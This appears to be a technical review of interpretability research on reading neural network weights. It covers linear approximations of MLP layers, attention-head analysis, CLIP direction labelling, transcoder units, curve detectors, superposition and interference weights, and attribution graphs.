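Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested how much worse language models would perform if an MLP layer were linear. He ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text from the WikiText dataset through a model, recorded an MLP layer's inputs and outputs, and used regression to fit a linear map from the inputs to the outputs. He then replaced the layer with the map and measured the change in perplexity on other text from the same dataset. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between.

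The table gives the increase in perplexity from replacing a single layer, for the cheapest and the most expensive layer in each model.

| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, without its first layer | 345 million | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 3.1% | 28.6% |
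| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 1.9% | 513.2% |

Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the smaller Pythia models. Replacing a layer tends to degrade a model most near its beginning or end, and little in the middle. But the degradation from replacing the first layer ranges from 1.77% in GPT-2 Large to 513% in Pythia-2.8B. Balogh suspects that this difference is partly because attention comes before the MLP in GPT-2, while Pythia runs them in parallel.

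If replacing a layer with a linear map does little harm to the model's performance, the layer isn't necessarily nearly linear. It may add so little to the residual stream that even a bad replacement would do little harm. Balogh mentions this possibility himself.

The averages also hide the cases where the nonlinearity matters. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP raised the loss on the median token by only 0.003. For one token in twenty, it raised the loss by 0.45 or more, which cuts the probability of the correct token by over a third. A list of the words that need the nonlinearity in one text does not carry over to another. Balogh found 221 tokens for which the replacement was harmful on average in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that were common enough to check in other articles, only 47 were still harmed, and the correlation between a token's average increase in loss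 in the two sets was 0.04. Whether a given word needs the nonlinearity seems to depend on its context.

His strongest claim is that some of these layers are "actively harmful", because GPT-2 Medium improved when he replaced four of them with linear maps and trained the rest of the model further. Perplexity fell by up to 13.5%, but it fell by 14.8% when he gave the intact model the same amount of extra training, which weakens the claim. Only a version that blended each linear map with the original MLP beat the intact model, with a 17.3% drop, and that version still uses the nonlinearity.

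Balogh's maps are also much less connected to the weights than Belrose and Rigg's. The regression uses only the layer's inputs and outputs, so a network with completely different neurons but the same outputs would yield the same map. Still, the results suggest that for many layers in small, rather old models, a linear description is a reasonable first approximation on text similar to that used to fit it. The largest model he tested has 2.8 billion parameters, and the same may not hold for current models.

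### Attention and normalisation

ReLU and GELU act on one neuron at a time. A transformer also contains two operations in which a number's effect depends on the numbers around it.

If the tokens have scores e₁, …, eₙ, softmax gives token k this share of the attention:

exp(eₖ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

Adding 5 to every attention score doesn't change how much attention each token receives, so a token's score alone doesn't determine its share. If one token scores 5 and ten others score 0, it receives 94% of the attention. With 1,000 others at 0 it receives 13%, and with 10,000 about 1.5%. The same head therefore copies one word in a short sentence but averages over a long document, even though the QK product and the token's own score are the same in both.

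Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention must eventually spread out as inputs get longer. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, no token in an input of n tokens can receive more than exp(δ)/n of the attention. They showed that every head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary has such a δ, which holds for inputs of any length. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item in sets of that size, but its attention became more even across items as they repeatedly doubled the size of the set.

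*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that for a token to keep a fixed share of attention, its lead in score has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. To keep 90% of the attention, a token needs a lead of 4.5 over ten other tokens and 9.1 over a thousand. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found an average gap of 5.69 between the highest and lowest scores in the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. A head with that gap can give no single token more than about 7% of its attention in that file. The largest gap was 14.78, which is enough for a head to attend almost entirely to one token.

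The weights limit how sharply a head can attend. The gap between two of its attention scores is at most twice the product of the largest singular value of QᵀK and the lengths of the two vectors that enter the score, and normalisation fixes those lengths. So a reader can sometimes tell from the weights that a head can't stay focused in long texts. But the limit doesn't determine where the head attends in a particular text.

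Normalisation makes a neuron's response depend on the whole residual stream. With the gains folded into the weights, its pre-activation under RMSNorm is

(w · x)/r + b

where r is the root mean square of the stream vector x. Suppose w · x is 5 and b is −1. If r is 2, the pre-activation is 1.5 and a ReLU neuron is on. If r is 10, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the neuron is off, although the stream contains exactly as much of the direction that the neuron responds to. The rest of the stream has simply become larger.

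A virtual weight is constant, but normalisation divides its effect by r, which varies from token to token and depends on everything else in the stream. Balogh's measurements in GPT-2 Medium give an idea of how r changes with depth. The part of the MLP's input that comes from the token itself stays about 3.1 long, while the part that earlier layers add from context grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23.

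Softmax and normalisation are easier to handle once someone has run the model on a particular sentence, because the attention proportions and the value of r are then known numbers. Holding them fixed turns attention into a weighted sum of OV outputs and normalisation into multiplication by a constant. This makes both steps linear for that sentence, but it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

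### What to add to the weights

For a single MLP layer with roughly Gaussian inputs, the weights and the inputs' means and covariances give the average effect of each neuron and of the whole layer. In GPT-2 small, those means and covariances amount to about 296,000 numbers, compared with 4.7 million weights in the layer. Explaining what the layer does beyond its linear part also requires knowing which neurons tend to be on together. A layer of n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, each with its own linear map, and finding out which ones occur requires data. The effect of attention depends on the other tokens' scores, and the effect of normalisation depends on the size of the residual stream.

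The input statistics usually come from a sample of text, so a description that relies on them can fail on other text. For example, when the mean of x is 1, the line fitted to ReLU(x − 1) is 0.5(x − 1) + 0.40. If the mean shifts to 4, the neuron typically outputs 3, but the line gives 1.9. If it shifts to −2, the neuron typically outputs 0, but the line gives −1.1, which a ReLU neuron cannot output.

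Balogh's experiments show a similar failure in a real model. He replaced four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with maps fitted to Wikipedia. Before any further training, perplexity rose by 17.9% on Wikipedia text and by 36.7% on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction. We would expect this difference if the maps had captured statistics of Wikipedia as well as what the layers do, though some of it may have other causes, such as the original layers mattering more for fiction.

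Keeping the weights and the statistics separate is more useful than having only the fitted map, because if the means and covariances change, a reader can use the new ones to recalculate every slope, Φ(m/s), without running the layer on the new text. For layers in the middle of a network, the reader would also need to know how the earlier layers change those statistics, which researchers can partly estimate from the weights. The reader can also work out from the weights exactly when a neuron would switch on, even if it was on for only one in 740 of the old inputs and the sample included none of them.

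## What has been read from the weights of ordinary trained networks?

The OV product of an attention head is linear. Once normalisation has rescaled a vector, the head transforms it in the same way on every input, so a reader can work out what the head would copy without knowing any means or covariances. This makes attention heads the easiest place to start. MLP layers and vision models are harder because researchers usually have to find out what the units respond to before they can interpret the weights between them.

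### A head that copies

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, every calculation starts and ends with tokens. Let eₛ be the vector that token s contributes to the residual stream, and let uₜ be the vector that picks out token t's score at the output. Elhage and colleagues described each head of such a model by two tables:

eᵢᵀ QᵀK eⱼ (how strongly token i attends to token j)

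uₜᵀ OV eₛ (how much attending to token s raises the score of token t)

Here is a made-up head small enough to read. The vocabulary is "Mary", "John" and "to", with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) at both the input and the output. The weights are

OV = [2 0.5; 0.5 2] and QᵀK = [−2 0; 0 −2]

If the head attends to "Mary", it writes OV(1, 0) = (2, 0.5) to the stream. The full second table is:

| Token attended to | Effect on "Mary" | Effect on "John" | Effect on "to" |
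|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| "John" | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| "to" | −2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |

Each token raises its own score most, so the head copies the token it attends to. In the first table, "to" gives either name an attention score of 2 and itself −4, so the head at "to" copies from the names. In the text "Mary to", it puts 99.8% of its attention on "Mary" and raises the score of "Mary" by almost 2.

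For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the second table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the score of that same mixture. The toy table has eigenvalues 7.5, 1.5 and 0, which fits a copying head. But positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that each token raises its own score the most. Suppose that attending to A raises only A's score, by 1, while attending to B raises A's score by 3 and B's by 1. Both eigenvalues are then 1.

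These tables need no experimental check in a one-layer model because, apart from normalisation, the output is exactly the token's own direct effect plus each head's table entries, weighted by attention.

With a second attention layer the algebra still works, but there are more terms because later heads read what earlier heads wrote. Suppose a first-layer head, with product O₁V₁, copies the previous token's vector into each position. A second-layer head's attention score for position j then includes

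eᵢᵀ QᵀK O₁V₁ eₖ

where k is the token just before position j. If this term is largest when i and k are the same token, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time. This is how an induction head continues a repeated pattern, and a reader can find it by multiplying the matrices of two heads. MLP layers end the exactness, because no product of matrices captures what they do to the stream.

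### Twenty operations in six language models

You can still calculate the second table for a head in a model with MLP layers, but it describes what the head would do if the stream at a token's position held only that token's original vector. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested how well this method, which they call MAPS, works in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B.

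They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, adjective to comparative, word to first letter and English to French. For each head and relation, they calculated the share of pairs (s, t) in which t is among the k tokens that the head promotes most for s. For most relations, k was 10, but it was 25 in the Llama models because they have a larger vocabulary. To find heads that suppress an answer, they ranked the tokens in reverse.

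A head counts as implementing a relation if it gets at least 15% of the pairs right, a threshold that was chosen partly by comparison with random heads. A head with no connection to capitals would very rarely put the right one in the top 10 of 50,000 tokens, so 15% is well above chance. However, a head can be labeled "country to capital" and still fail for most countries.

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models on prompts like "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head's output promoted. When they forced each head in Llama-3.1 8B to attend only to the word itself, the correlation across heads between the score from the weights and the score from the run was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. That version mainly tests whether the token's original vector is close enough to what the stream contains by the time it reaches the head. With normal attention, most correlations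 stayed high, but the one for "word to last letter" fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The readings also worked for names that the model splits into several tokens, although the tables only have entries for single tokens.

The stronger test was to remove the heads that MAPS had picked out for a relation and see whether the model could still do the task. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
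|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the capital heads did not hurt accuracy on other tasks, which went from 89% to 90%, but removing the comparative heads lowered it from 92% to 63%. Because the test removed up to 150 heads at a time, it shows that the weights can be used to find heads that matter for a relation, but not that a few heads account for most of the model's performance on it. In the Llama models, the drops in accuracy were often smaller.

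MAPS also found all of the name movers in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, along with 25 previously unreported heads that do similar things. Some of these 25 may play no part in that task, but a method that isn't tied to a set of sentences should find such heads too. Every head with a known role also turned out to have other roles.

Testing heads against a list of relations can reveal only the relations on the list. Elhelo and Geva therefore also looked for patterns without a list. For each head, they took the 30 tokens whose vectors the head lengthens most, relative to their original length, and listed the five tokens that each of these promotes. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern, and it found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps days to months, months to years and years to decades. Others complete word fragments, turning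 "inhib" into "inhibition". In a comparison with human judges, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

MAPS reads only the OV product, so it can't reveal when a head will attend to "France".

### Colours and backgrounds in CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors in a shared space. The image network is a transformer that works on patches of the image instead of tokens, so it has no vocabulary. But the text network can turn any phrase into a vector in the shared space, so a long list of phrases can serve as a vocabulary.

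Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, used this to label parts of attention heads. They folded the normalisation gains into the weights and split each OV product into singular vectors, as Franco and colleagues did for QK:

OV x = Σₖ σₖ vₖ (uₖ · x)

The head measures how much of the direction uₖ is present in the patch it attends to, and writes vₖ in proportion. Each head has 64 such pairs, for a total of 4,096 in the last four layers of the model they studied. To label vₖ, they mapped it into the shared space and searched 1.35 million phrases for five whose vectors add up to something close to the mapped vector.

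The five phrases nearest to a direction tend to be near-synonyms that leave out part of it. Phrases chosen only to reproduce the vector accurately make no sense together. Gentile and colleagues therefore scored each candidate on how much of the remainder it explains and how similar it is to the phrases already on the list. In one head in the last layer, the five phrases for the strongest writing direction were all about red, including "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The next few directions were purple, blue and orange. Another head deals with materials such as steel, paper and glass.

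To check the labels, the researchers replaced the writing directions in the last layer with the sums of phrases, which hardly changed CLIP's accuracy at classifying images. A more demanding test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that puts birds in front of the wrong habitat. A language model used the labels to pick out every direction related to backgrounds, and the researchers set the strengths of those directions to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of pictures. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered both figures slightly. An earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on a large image collection reached 81.8% and 68.0%, so labeling from the weights worked at least as well here.

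Other edits had much smaller effects. Boosting the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. With unsafe content suppressed, unsafe text queries retrieved the matching safe image 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%, compared with 46.3% for a version of CLIP trained for this purpose. Success on backgrounds therefore does not guarantee that the labels are precise enough for finer distinctions.

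A label for vₖ also describes only what the head writes, and the reading directions are harder to interpret. In the colour head, the third pair reads "yellow" and writes "blue". Gentile and colleagues reasonably take such pairs as a sign that the head specialises in colours, but the labels don't explain why it would turn one colour into another. The sign of each pair is arbitrary too. Flipping both uₖ and vₖ leaves OV unchanged, yet the phrases closest to −vₖ may be quite different from those closest to vₖ.

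The method uses some data, although the work's title describes it as data-free. Image and text vectors occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space, so Gentile and colleagues line them up by subtracting the average vector of about 12 million images. The phrase vectors are also activations of the text network. Still, using one average relies much less on data than recording every head's activations on thousands of images.

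### Transcoder units and context

WeightLens, the method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, describes the units of a transcoder, the sparse substitute for an MLP layer. Each unit has one vector that it reads the stream with and one that it writes with. The method works through the layers in order:

1. Multiply the unit's reading vector by every token's input vector, and keep the tokens that stand out by at least 4 standard deviations (4.5 in some models).
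2. Multiply the reading vector by the writing vectors of all units in earlier layers, keep those that stand out by 3 standard deviations, and borrow the tokens from their descriptions.
3. Run each candidate token through the model and keep it only if the unit responds.

The thresholds are high because many weights between units, including some large ones, are noise. WeightLens can also list the tokens the unit promotes at the output, but the third step can't check those.

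When a unit responds to a particular word wherever it appears, multiplying the weights identifies that word about as well as any other method. The unit's reading vector has to line up with the word's input vector, either directly or through an earlier unit, and the multiplication reveals this alignment. The usual alternative is to collect texts that activate the unit strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Those texts contain many other words, so the resulting descriptions tend to be too general.

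Golimblevskaia and colleagues had a language model score the descriptions of about 250 units per layer. WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher on whether text written to match them activated the unit, and on whether the unit responded more to that text than to random text. Descriptions based on activations scored higher on purity, which measures whether the unit stays inactive on unrelated text. This is probably because many units also respond to contexts that a list of tokens leaves out. No method scored well on whether altering a unit changes the model's output as its description implies.

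WeightLens found a confirmed description for 58.8% of units in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the rest depend on context. If f is a unit's reading vector, an earlier token at position j contributes to the unit through a head by

(share of attention on j) × f · OV xⱼ

Both f and OV are weights, but the attention and the stream vector xⱼ exist only when the model runs on text. A second method, CircuitLens, runs the model and uses this formula to find which earlier tokens made the unit respond.

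The words that activate one unit in the middle of Gemma-2-2B have no obvious common theme. By isolating the tokens that contributed through attention, CircuitLens found that the unit responds to things that the text has already mentioned or that come with words like "the", "this" or "former", a pattern that no list of tokens could express. A later unit activates on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases like "based on".

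When WeightLens fails on a unit, descriptions from activations are usually poor too. The missing descriptions therefore show that these units are hard to describe without tracing the inputs they receive through attention, not that activations alone would have done better.

### Rebuilding a curve detector

The Distill work on InceptionV1 relied most on activations and produced the most detailed account of an algorithm. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same neurons at every position in an image. The weights from one neuron to another form a small grid, and each cell shows how strongly the first neuron excites or inhibits the second from that relative position. In the first layer the inputs are red, green and blue, so anyone can view the weights as a picture. In deeper layers the inputs are hundreds of other neurons, and the grid between two neurons can't be interpreted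 without knowing what those neurons detect.

*Visualizing Weights* explains how the researchers put the grids of weights in context using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. The resulting picture serves as a label for the neuron. This method requires running the network, but it doesn't require photographs. Once the neurons at both ends of a connection have pictures, the weights between them can be interpreted. For example, the weights into a car neuron show that it detects windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part.

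The interesting connection often spans several layers, especially where signals pass through a narrow layer whose neurons each do several jobs. In these cases, the researchers multiplied the weights of consecutive layers together, replacing each nonlinearity with the closest linear function, and called the results expanded weights. One neuron, for example, takes its input from detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights show that these inputs together make it detect an absence of colour at the centre.

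Expanded weights fail where the nonlinearity matters. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of boundary detectors, which build on the neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). Those neurons respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Let a and b be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. A simplified boundary detector is

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

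The neuron responds to a change in texture in either direction. Increasing a raises its output when a is larger than b and lowers it when a is smaller. But the expanded weights from a and b are both zero (for a, 1 − 1 = 0), which wrongly suggests that the neuron ignores texture. The researchers suggest looking at the largest possible effect or at the effect on particular images, though the second option depends on data again.

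Curve detectors are the best-studied case. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in one layer, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. They devoted a whole article, *Curve Detectors*, to establishing that the neurons detect curves before using the weights to explain them. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's average activation, and many of the other images contained faint curves that he had missed. Simple drawings of curves could raise the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, though tiny changes to a drawing sometimes changed the response dramatically.

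The weights then showed how the neurons work. Early filters detect edges, and later neurons combine these into lines and rough curves. A curve detector has positive weights to the lines along its arc, each at the angle of the arc at that point. The ten neurons all use the same scheme, rotated, so understanding one explains most of the others.

To test this account, Olah set the weights of a new network by hand, following the account instead of copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the handmade neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, across a range of sizes and angles. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, and few other readings have passed such a demanding test. Building a working curve detector by hand requires some understanding of the algorithm, whereas a circuit found by ablation can pass its tests without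 anybody knowing what its parts do.

The test shows that the scheme is enough to detect curves, but it doesn't show that the original does nothing else. The handmade network handles colour and texture much worse than the original, so the account leaves out some of what the original weights do. The list of neurons was also incomplete. Sparse autoencoders have since found more curve detectors in InceptionV1 that fill gaps among those already known.

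### Which layers can people read?

Readings tend to work best in the early layers, where the residual stream still resembles the input, and in the late layers, where it already resembles the output. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, WeightLens describes many units in the early layers, few in the middle and somewhat more towards the end. Late units often complete set phrases, such as "apologize for". GPT-2 small has no such dip in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that rotary position embeddings explain the difference, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

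Gentile and colleagues labelled only the last four layers of CLIP, and even there the labels were less accurate and less coherent in layers further from the output. They say this is because earlier layers deal with simpler visual properties that the phrases don't describe well, and because the final projection suits only vectors that are nearly in their final form.

The results for MAPS differ from those for WeightLens. GPT-4o found patterns in 60–96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20–60% of those in the first and last layers. The difference between the methods makes sense because MAPS requires more of a head than WeightLens requires of a unit. The head's input has to resemble a token's original vector, and its output has to resemble the vectors used to score tokens at the end. Heads in early layers read nearly pure tokens, but Elhelo and Geva suggest that they write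 general-purpose information that later layers use and the output vocabulary can't express.

So depth is only a rough guide to what can be read from the weights. A better guide is whether words or phrases can describe both the input and the output of the calculation. When they can't, researchers have to run the network to find the labels, as they did for InceptionV1's neurons and for context-dependent transcoder units.

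## Why can a large weight between two understood features have no function?

Large weights can connect units in a language model that have nothing to do with each other, so even a researcher with reliable labels for two units can't conclude from a large weight alone that the model uses one to compute the other. This is one reason WeightLens runs the model to check the tokens it finds. Some connections between unrelated units make no difference on any text the model receives, and others make its predictions slightly worse. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

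### Three features in two dimensions

Take three features, "French", "recipe" and "Java code", and a residual stream with only two dimensions. The network gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

French = (1, 0), recipe = (−0.5, 0.87), Java = (−0.5, −0.87)

An early layer multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's activation and adds the results to the stream. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction. The virtual weight from one feature to another is therefore the dot product of their directions, which is 1 from a feature to itself and −0.5 between any two different features, such as "French" and "recipe". These negative weights serve no function, but some are unavoidable because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other.

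A ReLU after the reading step removes some of the damage. The numbers in each cell are for French, recipe and Java, in that order.

| Text | Activations | Read back | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French news | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French recipe | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French text with a hint of a recipe | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU turns the unwanted negative numbers into zeros and the result is exact. When two are active, each reduces the other, and a weak feature can disappear. So the weight of −0.5 between "French" and "recipe" causes errors if the input includes French recipes. The weight between "recipe" and "Java" is just as large but has no effect if no text is both a recipe and Java code, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the two cases.

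*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained small networks of this kind and found features arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The networks used superposition only when features were rarely active, because such features are seldom active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.03% of inputs. A network that represented two features exactly and left out the third would make errors on 1%.

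More dimensions make the overlaps smaller but don't remove them. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of all n² dot products add up to at least n²/m. (The table of dot products has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to n, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal.) With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, a typical overlap is at least 0.06. If the directions were random, the largest overlap among the more than 8 million pairs would be about 0.3.

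### When both layers are in superposition

In the example, the later layer only had to read back what the earlier one wrote. Usually a layer has to compute new features from old ones, and both sets are in superposition. Olah considered this case in a note on "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of early findings.

Suppose two layers each represent three features, A, B and C, by the same triangle, and the network needs a single connection of weight 1, from A in the first layer to A in the second. The matrix that provides it reads along A's direction and writes along A's direction. The virtual weight between any other pair is the overlap of its source with A multiplied by the overlap of its target with A:

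| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| To C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The network needed only one connection but ended up with nine. Olah's general rule is that the interference between two weights is proportional to the overlap between their source features times the overlap between their target features. Interference can also be useful. If the network needed a connection from B to B as well, the 0.25 already in the table would contribute to it.

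This rule assumes that the matrix is a sum of the connections the network needs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a case where it isn't. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, because it doubles positive and negative numbers alike. Adding up a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4.

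### A network whose correct weights are known

To study interference weights, it helps to have a network in which one knows what every weight ought to be. Olah and colleagues used the network from the 2022 work:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the activations of 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, and W compresses them into 20 dimensions. The network's task is to reproduce x. With enough dimensions, an ideal solution would give each feature a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the other 99. The virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of WᵀW, so ideally 9,900 of them would be zero.

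Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between each virtual weight and its ideal value. The second is based on the loss. A virtual weight is real if removing it alone increases the network's loss, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls. The two definitions can give different results. If a feature's weight to itself is 0.8 instead of the ideal 1, the first definition gives a real part of 1 and interference of −0.2. Under the second, the whole weight is real because removing it would increase the loss. The researchers mostly use the second definition, which doesn't require knowing the ideal weights.

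They then trained the network again from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had previously seen a similar pattern when they compared the output weights of two small language models, which suggests that those models had interference weights too.

In this simple network, taking the largest weights would find most of the real ones. This works less well in language models. In one of them, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had real and suspect weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a harder task, in which each output combines several inputs and 128 features share 16 dimensions, but they couldn't get a realistic overlap to last through full training.

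Another of their experiments shows how such weights get large. They made two groups of 100 features and activated features from only one group at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. As in the "recipe" and "Java" example, a negative weight between features that never occur together adds no error after the ReLU, so training doesn't keep it small.

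Testing each weight's effect on the loss is too slow for large models, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, and 10 million features make 100 trillion ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues compared faster substitutes, such as the size of a weight, how often it has an effect, and its average effect. These scored much better on how much of the total benefit they preserved than on how many real weights they found, because missing a weak connection does little harm. Olah and colleagues call all these results preliminary.

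Interference weights still have an effect whenever the right features occur together. Some researchers suspect that they help to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think a reader concerned with a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. Their caution is justified because "interference" here means interference on the training data, and an input designed to cause trouble can activate features together that never occurred together in training.

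### Why attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in larger models. They replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest version had 10 million units. The virtual weight from unit s to unit t is the dot product of t's reading vector with the sum of the vectors s writes before t reads.

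One unit promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights were to units with no clear connection to games. To see how common this was, the researchers sampled 1,000 units and looked at their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion joined units that were never active together. The sample could have missed rare text on which these units are active together, so this doesn't prove that the weights are interference.

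An attribution graph avoids the problem by including only what happens on a single prompt. The researchers run the model, record which units are active, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. They add a correction for the transcoder's errors so that the outputs match the model's exactly. The effect of s on t is then the activation of s times the weight between them, which now includes paths through the attention heads as well as the direct virtual weight. The pre-activation of t is the sum of these effects. Only about a hundred units are active at each token position, and a weight from an inactive unit contributes zero, however large it is. The researchers then remove the units and connections that influence the output least, which typically leaves a tenth of the units and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

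For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, units for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate units that promote the letters D, A and G, and those units promote "DAG". To test such graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed units and measured the effect on later ones. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence in the graphs and the measured effect was 0.72.

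Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. But each graph describes only one prompt and takes the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how an induction head found it. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive units, even when it matters that something switched a unit off.

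### Reweighting by what occurs together

To describe all prompts at once, Ameisen and colleagues went back to the virtual weights and multiplied each by a statistic of the data. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already separated the influence of one transcoder unit on another into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. The simplest combination, expected residual attribution (ERA), is the virtual weight times the average activation of the source, counting the source as zero wherever the target is inactive. TWERA, the measure that Golimblevskaia and colleagues also use, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

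TWERA = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

V is the virtual weight, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of source and target, and E is an average over the data. In this made-up example, the target is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 1:

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation when the target is active | TWERA | What the source does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since it never occurs with the target |
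| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Switches the target on |
| C | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | Adds the same amount on every token |
| D | −5 | 0 | 0 | Switches the target off |

TWERA correctly drops A. For the unit that promotes the names of games, it kept the sensible connections, including one to a unit for Ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones.

But sources C and D show two weaknesses of TWERA that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. A tiny weight, like C's, can rank first because its source is very active, so TWERA does more than filter out interference. D controls the target but gets the same score as A, because D reliably switches the target off and the two are never active together. Any filter based on units being active together will miss this kind of connection.

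Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by limiting their analysis to addition. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the units active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these units made sense without reweighting. For example, units that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from units that respond to 6 plus 9 or 7 plus 8. This works for addition because researchers can list the relevant inputs, which they can't do for most of what a language model does.

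### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

None of this showed that a particular weight in a trained language model made its predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, built a model small enough to test for this. It has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so the products of its matrices are exact.

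They trained a transcoder with 4,096 units to stand in for the MLP layer, then wrote out every virtual weight. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 in total:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to output scores | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to transcoder units | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder units to output scores | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to output scores, through the heads | 83.9 million |
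| Inputs to transcoder units, through the heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, for the attention scores | 104.9 million |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded one has about 331 million. The expanded model computes the same outputs, apart from a correction for the transcoder's errors, but each connection has its own number.

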